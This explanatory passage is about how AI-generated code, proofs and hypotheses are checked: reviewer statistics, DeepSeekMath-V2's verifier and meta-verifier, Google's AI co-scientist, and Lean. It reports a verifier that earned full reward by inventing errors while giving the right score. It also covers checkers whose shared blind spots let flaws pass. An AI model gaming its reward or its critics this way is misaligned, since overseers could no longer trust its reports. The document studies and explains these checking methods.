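A reviewer who reads the code can catch some of these faulty programs. Suppose 16 of every 100 passing programs are wrong, and a reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 76 right programs and 5 wrong ones get through, so the share of right programs rises from 84% to 94%. This assumes the reviewer can spot faults that the tests missed, such as the missing case for even-length lists. If the programmer, the tester and the reviewer all misread the task in the same way, as one actor misread the name `double_the_difference`, a wrong program will pass both the tests and the review.

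### Checking the critic's objections

A proof written in ordinary language has no test suite, so DeepSeekMath-V2 relies on a trained critic, the verifier. It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, training rewarded the verifier only for using the right format and for matching scores given by mathematicians. Shao and colleagues noticed that, on a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score while listing errors that didn't exist.

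Their remedy is "meta-verification", in which a second model reads the proof and the critique and judges whether the objections are real and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of critiques to train this second model. The verifier's reward then became

reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the critique

so a critique full of invented errors earned little even when its score was right. The average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so a fault that it shares with the verifier would not show up in the figure.

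Judging an objection is easier than finding one, which let Shao and colleagues automate much of the grading. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many critiques, and several meta-verifications voted on each critique that reported a problem. If the votes upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they upheld no objection, it received a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

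The finished system uses one model to write and check proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferably ones that found problems, and writes a revision for each pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence against a flaw only if the model can sometimes detect that flaw. If each check misses it 90% of the time and the checks are independent, a proof with the flaw passes all 64 about 0.1% of the time. If the model never recognises the flaw, the proof passes every time. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject many correct proofs. If each check wrongly objects 1% of the time, a flawless proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

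Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs on 24 competition problems and judged 20 fully correct. Those 20 had passed all 64 checks, and on the other four problems the model had usually found the real faults in its own proof. This is a good record for a critic with no outside feedback during the search, but the sample is small. Even if every proof that passed was correct, a sample of 20 is compatible with up to about 14% of passing proofs being wrong.

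### Hypotheses that only an experiment can test

Google's AI co-scientist proposes scientific hypotheses, which are even harder to verify from text. A generation agent writes them after exploring the literature and simulating debates. A reflection agent reviews them, using web searches and simulations among other methods. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in a tournament of debates, and an evolution agent combines, simplifies and extends them. The system also summarises why hypotheses won or lost and gives the summary to the other agents, so later hypotheses can avoid the same weaknesses.

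A search can show that a hypothesis is old or contradicts published results, but it can't show that a new one is true. The tournament can't either, because it only ranks hypotheses against one another, and one will come first even if all of them are false. True hypotheses are presumably rare among new ones, so a fallible critic's approval is weak evidence. In the earlier example where 1% of candidates were right, the critic accepted 11 wrong answers for every right one.

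A laboratory experiment can also give a wrong result, but usually for reasons unrelated to a language model's mistakes, so it works much like a second critic with independent errors. However, agents can propose hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that *Nature* had published its latest research on the system and that individual researchers would get access to it. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) said that the biggest question for policymakers and science funders was how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

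### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle comes very close to an ideal verifier. It is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, unless there is a fault in the small core that does the checking. Agents can therefore search for proofs by any method. A critic that misjudges a proof strategy slows the search, but it can't make the proof assistant accept a false theorem.

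According to Shao and colleagues, the formal system AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, using heavy computation. Another formal system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the same number in ordinary language, but mathematicians had to read its proofs to confirm the result. Progress in ordinary-language reasoning helps formal systems, because an informal proof can guide the search for a formal one.

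A proof assistant still leaves the specification to people, because it checks the theorem as someone has written it in the formal language. This is a valid theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem always_seven (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

Lean accepts a proof that every natural number below zero equals 7, because no natural number is below zero and so the condition can never hold. This mistake is easy to spot in a short theorem, but a long list of conditions can contradict itself in ways that are hard to see, and any conclusion then follows. A formal definition may also differ slightly from the one mathematicians use. Someone who wants to rely on a checked theorem therefore has to read its statement and the definitions behind it, but can skip the proof.
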